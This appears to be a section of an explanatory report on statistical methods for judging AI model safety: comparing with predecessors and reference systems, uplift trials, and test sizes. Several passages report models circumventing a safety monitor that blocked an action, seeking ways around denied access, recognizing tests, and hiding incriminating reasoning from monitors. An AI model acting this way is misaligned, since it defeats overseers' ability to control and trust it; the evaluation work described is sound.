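A new model may also recognize tests more often than its predecessor and behave well for that reason. OpenAI checked for this when it replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol. The model received 42 flags for more serious misbehavior, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 36%. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 4.76% of tasks, up from 2.56%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which any of three models showed such awareness, the fall was about 37%. That is reassuring, although a model could recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

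### Old scores are a poor baseline

OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier system cards with its latest results, because policies, graders and test data change. The scores it gives for older models may also come from later versions of those models.

One test in the card measures whether a model tries to get around a safety monitor that has just blocked its action. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of attempts. Less than three weeks later, after slight changes to the set of alignment tests, the figure was 7.3%. A new model with a failure rate of 6% would have looked worse than its predecessor by the first figure and better by the second.

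Each time a developer tests a new model, it should rerun the old one on the same prompts with the same grader. Anthropic updates its tests and cautions that scores for its earlier models differ from those in previous system cards.

### Anthropic's mixed results

Anthropic reports regressions more openly for Claude Mythos 5.1. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to conversations), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single harmful requests, down from 97.09% for Mythos 5, so the failure rate rose from 2.91% to 5.33%. Given the published margins of error, 0.73 and 0.20 points, this change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model would have failed all three rules in the table above.

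Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included details about how to do something more safely. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Fable 5 scored 99.54%. The regression therefore mattered mainly to developers who build on the model without such instructions. Anyone writing a non-regression rule has to specify which version of the product it covers.

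The developer should also name the predecessor before testing, because the result can depend on which earlier model is chosen. In its automated audit of behavior, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse on overall misaligned behavior than Claude Opus 5, the more recent release, but better than Mythos 5, the previous model in the same line.

Some of Anthropic's smaller tests could have missed large changes. In long conversations about child safety, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time (±6 points), compared with 89% (±5) for Mythos 5. Anthropic says its results in this area are within the margin of error of recent models. If these are 95% margins for independent samples, the new model could be anywhere from about 3 points better to 13 points worse. The data don't show a regression, but they also don't rule out a doubling of the failure rate.

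### How small losses add up

Even a well-chosen margin can let the failure rate grow over successive releases if the developer compares each model only with its latest predecessor. Suppose each release may have a failure rate up to 10% higher than the last, and each uses the full allowance. After eight releases, the failure rate would be 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times the original. Model A's 1.0% would become 2.1%, and the 100 harmful responses a day would become 214.

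Each step would be hard to notice. In a test with 3,000 prompts, the first step would raise the expected number of failures from 30 to 33, an increase that chance could easily explain. A direct comparison between Model A and the eighth release would show about 30 failures against 64, a highly significant difference.

A strict non-inferiority test slows the drift, because a model that is truly 10% worse would pass only about 2.5% of the time. But with very large tests, a developer could get eight models in a row through, each 9% worse than the one before, and the failure rate would nearly double. Developers usually try to make their models safer, so such steady drift is a worst case. It's most likely where safety competes with something customers want, such as fewer refusals.

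Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or capping cumulative losses across releases. If Model A were the fixed reference, or anchor, the developer might require every later model to fail no more than 10% more often than Model A. If one release reached that limit, the next could not fail any more often. The developer would have to keep Model A and rerun it whenever the prompts or the grader changed, because its old score would no longer be a fair baseline.

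An anchor alone would allow backsliding. If the developer releases Model B with a failure rate of 0.6%, its successor could return to 1.0% and still match Model A. A better rule would compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the anchor. An absolute limit, such as a maximum failure rate of 1.2% for every release, also stops the drift and doesn't require the developer to preserve an old model, but it does need a stable test.

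*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU code described earlier, allows a model to count as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a safe reference model, "within a negligible margin of error." The developer is then exempt from some requirements for that model, including outside evaluation. The Future of Life Institute notes that the developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

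The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have completed the full risk assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled another model therefore can't serve as the reference for the next one, which prevents small losses in safety from accumulating over successive models. The exception for older models is a weaker safeguard, since some of them may never have been assessed as thoroughly. However, a company can't use an older model as a reference if it has reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

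### When improvement is the best available standard

Nobody has worked out a tolerable failure rate for many of the behaviors that developers now test. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model respects a barrier it meets while working, such as a denied request for access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. A limit is hard to set because OpenAI ran the test mainly on low-stakes situations and without the wider safeguards that might stop a model from getting around the barrier. Astra's 19% rate is therefore weak evidence of how much harm it would do in ordinary use.

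The comparison is still informative. Both models faced the same situations, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the gap, and OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra. If the choice is between these two models, Astra is better in this respect, and an arbitrary fixed target would add little.

This argument is strongest when the old model is already in wide use, the new one will replace it, and a failure by either does about the same harm. The last condition often doesn't hold for more capable models. If each of Model B's failures did twice as much harm as each of Model A's, its 0.6% failure rate would do as much harm as a 1.2% rate from Model A, and the replacement would make users worse off. Astra is much better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so equal rates of harmful cyber responses would not mean equal risk.

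Models can also improve in most respects while becoming harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned and more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI monitors that reasoning for misbehavior. A rule that a new model can't be worse on any measure would have blocked the release, while a rule based on overall improvement would have needed a way to weigh fewer observed failures against a weaker ability to observe them.

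## Judging a model against a reference system or a human control group

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

A public benchmark that compares chatbots from different companies needs a common reference, because the chatbots have different predecessors. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, divides each chatbot's failure rate by that of a reference system and converts the ratio into one of five grades. According to MLCommons, the official test in version 1.1 has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, with 1,000 for each of 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. A group of AI models labels each response as a violation or not.

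MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the reference as a composite of the two best-performing "accessible models". Accessible models have fewer than 15 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) and relatively open weights, meaning that people can download and run them. The composite takes the worse of the two models' failure rates, both overall and within each category, so at least two accessible models always earn a grade of Good or better.

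| Grade | Failures compared with the reference | Failure rate if the reference fails 1.5% | Failure rate if the reference fails 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times as many | Up to 0.75% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 0.75% to 2.25% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 2.25% to 4.5% | 1.5% to 3.0% |
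| Poor | 3 times as many or more | 4.5% or more | 3.0% or more |

In the invented example, Model B's failure rate of 0.6% is 0.4 times the reference system's 1.5%, so its grade is Very Good. If the reference improves to 1.0%, the ratio rises to 0.6 and Model B drops to Good, although its answers haven't changed. Model B would be graded Fair against a reference at 0.4% and Poor against one at 0.2%.

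Excellent is the exception because it is a fixed target. Model B would have to cut its failures from 18 to 3 in 3,000 prompts to reach it, however weak the reference was. The lower grades have no fixed limit, so if the reference failed 20% of the time, a chatbot that failed 10% of the time would be Very Good.

MLCommons describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one place and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another. The ratio supports only the first description, because it doesn't show that the reference itself is acceptable. MLCommons does warn that a good grade means a system is relatively safe, not free of risk.

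Choosing the best or second-best accessible model as the reference can greatly affect the results. In version 1.0, Google's Gemma 2 9b, which is small enough to count as accessible, earned a grade of Very Good. The reference, which was the second-best accessible model, must therefore have failed at least twice as often as the best one. If MLCommons had used the best one as the reference, every system's ratio would have at least doubled.

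A ratio also has sampling error from both systems. Model B's 18 failures and the reference's 45 give a ratio of 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval, about 0.23 to 0.69, extends well into the Good range.

Using a reference offers some protection against grading errors because the same grader labels both systems' responses. If the grader missed a fifth of all failures, both rates would fall by a fifth and the ratio would stay at 0.4. Safe responses that the grader wrongly flags do change the ratio. If it flagged 0.5% of them, Model B's measured rate would be about 1.1% and the reference's about 2.0%, so the ratio would rise to 0.55 and Model B would drop to Good.

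### Updating the reference

When small open models improve, the reference becomes stricter without anyone having to agree on a new number. This is useful in a fast-moving field, but it can hide progress, because if every model halved its failure rate, the ratio of each model's rate to the reference's would stay the same. MLCommons ties each official score to a specific benchmark release, and anyone comparing grades across releases also needs the underlying failure rates.

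The scale has been stable. In June 2026 MLCommons still defined Poor and Fair by the same multiples of the reference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps all five bands for a newer test of how well models withstand jailbreaks. It extends the accessible category to models of up to about 31 billion parameters. If the smaller models stay in the pool, this can make the reference stricter but not more lenient, because adding models cannot make the second-best result worse.

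Maple and colleagues grade each model on ordinary prompts and again on jailbreaks, and both times they compare its failure rate with the reference's failure rate on ordinary prompts. Suppose the reference fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 6% of jailbreaks, while another model fails on 2% and 4%. The other model's ratio to the fixed 2% rises from 1 to 2 under attack, and its grade falls from Good to Fair. If the benchmark used the reference's 6% for jailbreaks instead, the ratio would fall to 0.67 and the grade would stay at Good, even though the model fails twice as often on jailbreaks as on ordinary prompts.

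### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Some developers of open-weight models judge a model against the tools that people already have. Under this added-risk criterion, also known as marginal risk, a model passes if its release would add little to the harm that people can already do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also criticizes most evaluations for not measuring models systematically against such baselines.

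The AI company Reflection tested Beam, an open-weight model, alongside 12 comparable open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This rating means that, relative to comparable open-weight models, Beam doesn't materially help attackers more than defenders or materially add to existing threats.

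| Biology test | Beam | Best other open model | Human expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology, text questions only | 52.0% | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human pathogens | 61.0% | 60.7% | 31% |

Beam beat the expert reference on all four tests, by 15 to 31 percentage points, but it beat the best other open model on only one, by 0.3 points. A developer that treated expert performance as a warning line would have four warnings, while one that used the added-risk criterion, which compares Beam with other open models, would find the same scores reassuring.

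The verdict depends on how much extra capability counts as "material." If the limit were 2 points above the best open model, for example, Beam would pass on all four tests.

Reflection also reports that Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. This refusal rate deserves less weight for an open-weight model because users can retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that retraining can weaken a model's protections after release, and that a comparison made on release day therefore doesn't establish how much harm the model could do later.

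The same paper also recommends comparing open models with proprietary ones. But two models with equal scores can carry different risks, because a company that hosts its model can block a user or add safeguards, while nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Comparing Beam with other open-weight models avoids this problem.

A model can pass a comparison with existing systems even if its release might add some capability. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on questions about practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, but OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release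 could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI evidently considered that addition small enough to accept.

### The EU's rule and OpenAI's response to rivals

Reflection compared Beam with the models that were available, whether or not they should have been available. The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" rule is stricter because the reference model must normally have completed a full risk assessment.

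*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, illustrates the rule with a family of models. A developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together could show that Opus is safe, apply similar safeguards to the other two, and do very little further work on them. This makes sense if Opus is the most capable of the three. Fully assessing Haiku, the smallest, wouldn't justify doing so little work on Opus, because Opus would presumably score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities.

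When OpenAI updated its safety policy in April 2025, it said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the rival's.

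Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new policy focused on this provision. It could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's conditions make it harder for the company to relax its safeguards quietly, but the condition limiting added risk becomes easier to meet after a rival has released a dangerous model. At that point, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds less to the total risk.

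The provision is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so the provision may change.

### Drifting together

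If every developer compares its models with everyone else's, the industry can become more dangerous while each company passes. Suppose a criterion allows a new open model to score up to 3 points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous biology knowledge. If five companies in turn use the full allowance, the best score rises by 15 points. No single company could have stopped the rise by tightening its own rule.

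The results for Beam are consistent with this concern. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the human pathogens test, so a new model can now exceed it by a wide margin and still add little risk. Added-risk criteria may not have caused these high scores, because developers have commercial and scientific reasons to make models good at biology.

The reply is that withholding a model doesn't reduce risk if releasing it wouldn't add any. An attacker who can't use Beam can use one of the others, and everyone else loses a model that refuses more dangerous requests than most of them do. This is a good argument about a single release if the alternatives are as useful and as easy to get. It doesn't show that the industry's total risk is acceptable, and it gives nobody a reason to reduce that total.

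A developer can prevent the drift by keeping the baseline fixed. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. METR quotes a similar rule from Google DeepMind, which measures additional expected harm against a "baseline without generative AI." Under either rule, the fifth company in the example would have to count all 15 points. Meta, by contrast, asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once one company has released a model that enables the scenario, the next company's model may no longer do so uniquely.

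Eventually every new model will exceed a frozen baseline, and comparing a release with that baseline can't show whether it makes matters worse or changes nothing. Frozen baselines are also hard to recreate in an experiment, since people who search the web today may find answers written by AI. A developer could use the frozen baseline to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and a current baseline to estimate how much difference its own release would make.

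### Human experts as the reference

Human experts don't improve as quickly as AI models, so their scores give a steadier reference. But the result depends on which people take the test and which of their scores the developer uses. In the RNA design test described earlier, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people and set thresholds at the 75th percentile and the best score. With so few participants, the 75th percentile among all similar specialists could plausibly lie anywhere from the 8th-best to the 21st-best score in the group. The best score also depends on group size, because the best of 200 people will usually beat the best of 57.

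The scoring rule also affects how to interpret the expert references for Beam. In the molecular biology test, each question lists four to ten statements, and a respondent earns credit only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. An expert who misjudges one of ten statements gets nothing for that question, so a reference of 33% doesn't mean that experts know only a third of the subject.

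Those experts answered questions matched to their own fields, while the models answered all 200. Most of the experts would probably have done worse on the full test, so the comparison understates the models' advantage in breadth. But most companies describe the threat as a beginner using a model, and a model that knows more than a virologist may not be able to give a beginner a virologist's abilities.

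### Comparing people with and without a model

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who have only ordinary tools such as web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model works alone. If the model alone does as well as the people using it, they may just be passing on its answers.

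Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and say that it deserves the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio could also be luck. If 5% of people could succeed unaided, a control group of ten would have no successes about 60% of the time.

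Testers can't ask people to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that performance on a safer task predicts performance on related tasks before drawing conclusions about the dangerous one.

Reflection ran a trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the model assigned to them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading open model. They did no laboratory work, and an expert scored the plans.

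The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial doesn't fully support that conclusion. Reflection had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift from either Beam or Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was a reasonable control for the narrower question of whether Beam adds risk to what is already available. Although the many zeros suggest that most novices would make no progress, an attack may need only one person who does well. One high score among ten Kimi users is compatible with a true share of high scorers from under 1% to about 45%.

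### What the largest laboratory trial found

In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory work with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate to more than a doubling, so the result doesn't show that the models were safe. A headline saying that AI made no significant difference would have the same weakness as a developer's claim of no significant regression.

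Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the separate tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This doesn't prove danger either, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and values below 1, which would mean that AI made success less likely.

Whether the interval is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. It lies entirely below 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about. If Hong and colleagues had set a limit of 5 for a typical task in advance, their models would have passed, but a limit of 2 would have made the result inconclusive.

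A limit for a single task may also be too high for a whole sequence. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. At the upper end of the interval, the combined increase would exceed a factor of 5 after two steps.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) argues that controlled trials are hard to interpret unless researchers specify the threshold beforehand. Its own test, however, is whether access to a model improves attack plans by a statistically significant amount compared with public tools. If a model passed whenever the improvement was not significant, developers would have an incentive to run small trials, which are less likely to detect a real improvement.

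### Sizing a trial to rule out danger

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to start from the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern and give the trial at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. This level of statistical power is higher than in many studies because missing a danger is worse here than raising a false alarm. For the same reason, they warn against strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once, which can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results with and without the corrections.

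The number of participants needed depends heavily on the uplift that researchers want to detect. The table assumes two groups of equal size, the conventional 0.05 significance threshold, and a completion rate of 6.6% without AI, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Uplift to detect | Completion rate with AI | People needed for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 33% | About 105 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | About 1,050 |
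| 1.4 times | 9.2% | About 5,400 |

Hong and colleagues' study had 153 participants, enough to detect a fivefold increase in completion, but it had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling.

When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out larger effects in either direction. For a safety verdict, only the upper limit matters, because making novices worse at laboratory work is not a reason to withhold a model. With only that limit, the test works like the non-inferiority rule for a new model.

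*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that such trials in real laboratories will most likely be too small to have enough statistical power, and argues that they should combine numerical results with observations of how participants worked. The table supports this prediction for small effects, because few organizations could train and supervise 1,050 novices in a laboratory, let alone do so again for each new model.

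Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring a step that more people complete. If half the control group succeeded at a step, about 300 people would be enough to detect an uplift of 1.4 times with 95% power. But success at one step is weaker evidence about the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running new trials as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. This would save time, but the predictions would require past trials large enough to measure uplift accurately.

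## How many test cases a pass requires

A harm test usually needs many more prompts than an uplift trial needs participants, because developers want to confirm failure rates well below 1%. But running a prompt costs far less than training a novice in a laboratory.

### When a model never fails

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, its chance of handling n random, independent prompts safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 1% failure rate would handle 100 prompts safely about 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 prompts is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

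To find the upper confidence bound after a clean result, the tester looks for the failure rate that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Higher rates would make a clean result even less likely, so the tester can rule them out at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

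AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.58% by the rule of three and 0.57% by the exact formula. A perfect score on AdvBench would therefore not show that a model meets the 0.5% target in the invented example.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean prompts needed, 95% confidence | Clean prompts needed, 99% confidence |
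|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. The same formula applies to any kind of error. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses it for a detector of AI-written text, which must check 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

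The 95% in a 95% bound describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests, not the probability that the model is safe. The calculation also assumes independent prompts, and near-copies of one prompt add much less information.

### When a model sometimes fails

If a pass requires a perfect score, good models will often fail. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the target rate, would fail at least one of 598 prompts about 45% of the time.

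A tester can allow some failures by running more prompts. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact upper bound on the failure rate for any number of failures, k. The bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. To show a rate below 0.5%, the tester needs 598 prompts with no failures, 947 with one, or about 2,100 with five.

Model B had 18 failures in 3,000 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.89% on its failure rate. The developer can't show that Model B meets the 0.5% target, and more prompts wouldn't help if the model kept failing on 0.6% of them. The test doesn't show that Model B misses the target either, because that would take at least 23 failures. If the criterion requires proof either way, any count from 9 to 22 is inconclusive.

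The original rule in the example let a model pass with 14 or fewer failures, so that its observed rate was below 0.5%. A rule that requires the upper bound to be below 0.5% allows only 8. The two rules treat the same models very differently:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 14 or fewer failures | Chance of passing with 8 or fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 0.4% | 77% | 15% |
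| 0.5% | 47% | 4% |
| 0.7% | 7% | 0.1% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false passes, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.4%, which meets the standard, now fails 85% of the time. The developer would need about 29,000 prompts to give that model an 80% chance of passing, while 3,000 are more than enough for a model at 0.2%. A developer that expects to pass the stricter rule should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the target.

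Anyone who publishes a limit should state whether it applies to the observed failure rate or to the upper confidence bound on that rate. Three failures in 3,000 prompts would meet AILuminate's 0.1% limit for its top grade, but the upper bound would be about 0.26%. With the same observed rate on the official test's 12,000 prompts, the upper bound would be lower but still above 0.1%.

### Bounding one model and comparing two

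A test can be large enough to show that one model's failure rate is low but too small to show that it is lower than another model's. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, estimated the statistical power of eight public test suites to detect a difference between two models. She assumed failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, simulated 8,000 pairs of tests at each suite's size, and compared the results with a one-sided significance test.

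| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

These four suites include the ones with the lowest and highest power of the eight. A developer would need about 3,679 prompts per model to compare two models with 80% power, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. But 299 prompts with no failures are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% for one model, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. Comparisons need more prompts because chance affects both models' results and the difference between two low rates is small.

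The 3,000 prompts per model in the invented example give about 73% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If Models A and B truly fail 1.0% and 0.6% of the time, the developer had only slightly better than an even chance of finding a significant improvement, even with a one-sided test. The developer would need about 6,100 prompts per model for 80% power.

XSTest and SafetyBench set the two ends of Kaur's range, but neither measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that a model should answer, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Power is about 20% for AdvBench and HarmBench, the two suites of harmful requests in the table. Kaur's simulation treats the two models' results as independent, although testing both on the same prompts could give more power.

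The failure rates are assumptions too. Kaur based them on published estimates, which are scarce for the most advanced models, and applied the same rates to every suite. With a starting rate of 8%, half the suites have enough power to detect a drop to 4%. She acknowledges that her mathematics is elementary and that the bound for a test without failures dates to a 1983 medical paper. The assumed rates affect her exact percentages but not her main conclusion that tests of a few hundred prompts provide little information about rates of 0.01%.

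The problem is easy to see in the chance that a model will produce a perfect score despite its failures:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score on a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. It would give about 10 harmful responses a day if it received the 10,000 harmful requests assumed earlier. A developer that reports "no harmful responses" after such a test has shown only that the model's failure rate is probably below 0.57%.

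### How the costs of errors set the evidence required

The 95% standard is a convention, and a developer could reasonably demand more evidence where a false pass would do great harm. Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed from three quantities. The loss ratio, L, is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one. The prior odds, O₀, are the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable.

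The developer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after the test. Releasing the model minimizes the expected cost if those odds are no higher than 1 ÷ L, so the likelihood ratio must be no higher than:

τ = 1 ÷ (L × O₀)

Suppose an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer thinks the model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1%, which is unsafe, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. The prior odds are 1, so τ is 0.01. Each clean prompt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.995. After 915 clean prompts, the odds are just below 1 to 100 and the developer can release the model.

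If a false pass were 1,000 times as bad as a delay, rather than 100 times, the developer would need 1,372 clean prompts, only about 50% more. If the ratio stayed at 100 but the developer had to distinguish harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need 9,204. The size of the test therefore depends much more on how rare the harm is than on how bad a false pass would be.

The developer can use this calculation to work out what a clean result would prove, but not how likely one is. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 prompts without failing. The same method can account for failures. Each failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, because the unsafe model fails twice as often as the acceptable one, and it takes about 138 more clean prompts to offset that increase.

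A single failure can be evidence that a model is safe. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the unsafe model would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 7. Seeing no failures lowers them by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing no failures lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3, while seeing one raises them by a factor of 1.5. A developer testing for rare harms should therefore give more weight to a single failure than to no failures.

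People will disagree about the loss ratio and the prior odds. The developer has a reason to choose a low loss ratio, because other people bear most of the harm from a false pass. If the developer stated both numbers before the test, others could see how much weight it gives to their safety. The formula also covers only two possible failure rates, so it doesn't show what to do about a model that fails 0.7% of the time.

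### Stopping a test early

Testers often want to stop testing once the answer seems clear. If they check the results repeatedly and stop when they like them, ordinary confidence bounds are no longer valid.

Suppose a developer plans a test of 598 prompts and the model fails once. The developer extends the test to 947 prompts, then to about 1,260 if there is a second failure, and continues this way until the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate falls below 0.5%. If the developer allows up to four extensions, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% will pass about 12% of the time, although it should pass no more than 5% of the time.

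A sequential test avoids this problem because its error rates account for the repeated checks. In the sequential probability ratio test, the tester updates the likelihood ratio after every prompt and stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits. To distinguish failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, with about a 5% chance of each kind of error, the tester can set the limits at 1/19 and 19. A model would pass after 585 clean prompts, plus about 138 more for each failure. It would fail early with, for example, 5 failures in the first 108 prompts. A pass rules out a failure rate of 1% but doesn't rule out 0.5%.

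*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies sequential testing to dangerous capabilities. The test uses the number of successes at a dangerous task to judge whether the true success rate is below a safety threshold. When the capability is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees. A single run can still take longer than the fixed-length test, so a developer needs to set a maximum number of trials and should treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

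Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose corrections for testing many capabilities at once. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

Testers can also check the results in batches. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from clinical trials in which the tester fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter cutoff at each one. One of its stopping rules ends the test when a model's score is clearly above or below a threshold, which suits a fixed target. But the method assumes that the results are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when a model has only a few failures.

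Their best-known saving also doesn't apply to low failure rates. Arviv and colleagues cut the cost of testing vision-language models by 80% when they accepted a margin of 2.5 percentage points on either side of the score. That margin is five times a target failure rate of 0.5%, so a developer with that target would learn almost nothing about whether a model met it.

The same caution applies to optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when estimates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine settings, with little effect on the scores. The lowest success rate in those settings was about 5%. When estimated performance falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the uncertainty range by five before deciding whether to stop, so that testers don't miss rare but important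 successes. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch checked it separately. With the default multiplier and the precision used in those settings, testing could still stop when the range was almost 1 percentage point wide. That is often too wide to establish that a rate is below 0.5%, so a tester with that target would need a stricter setting.

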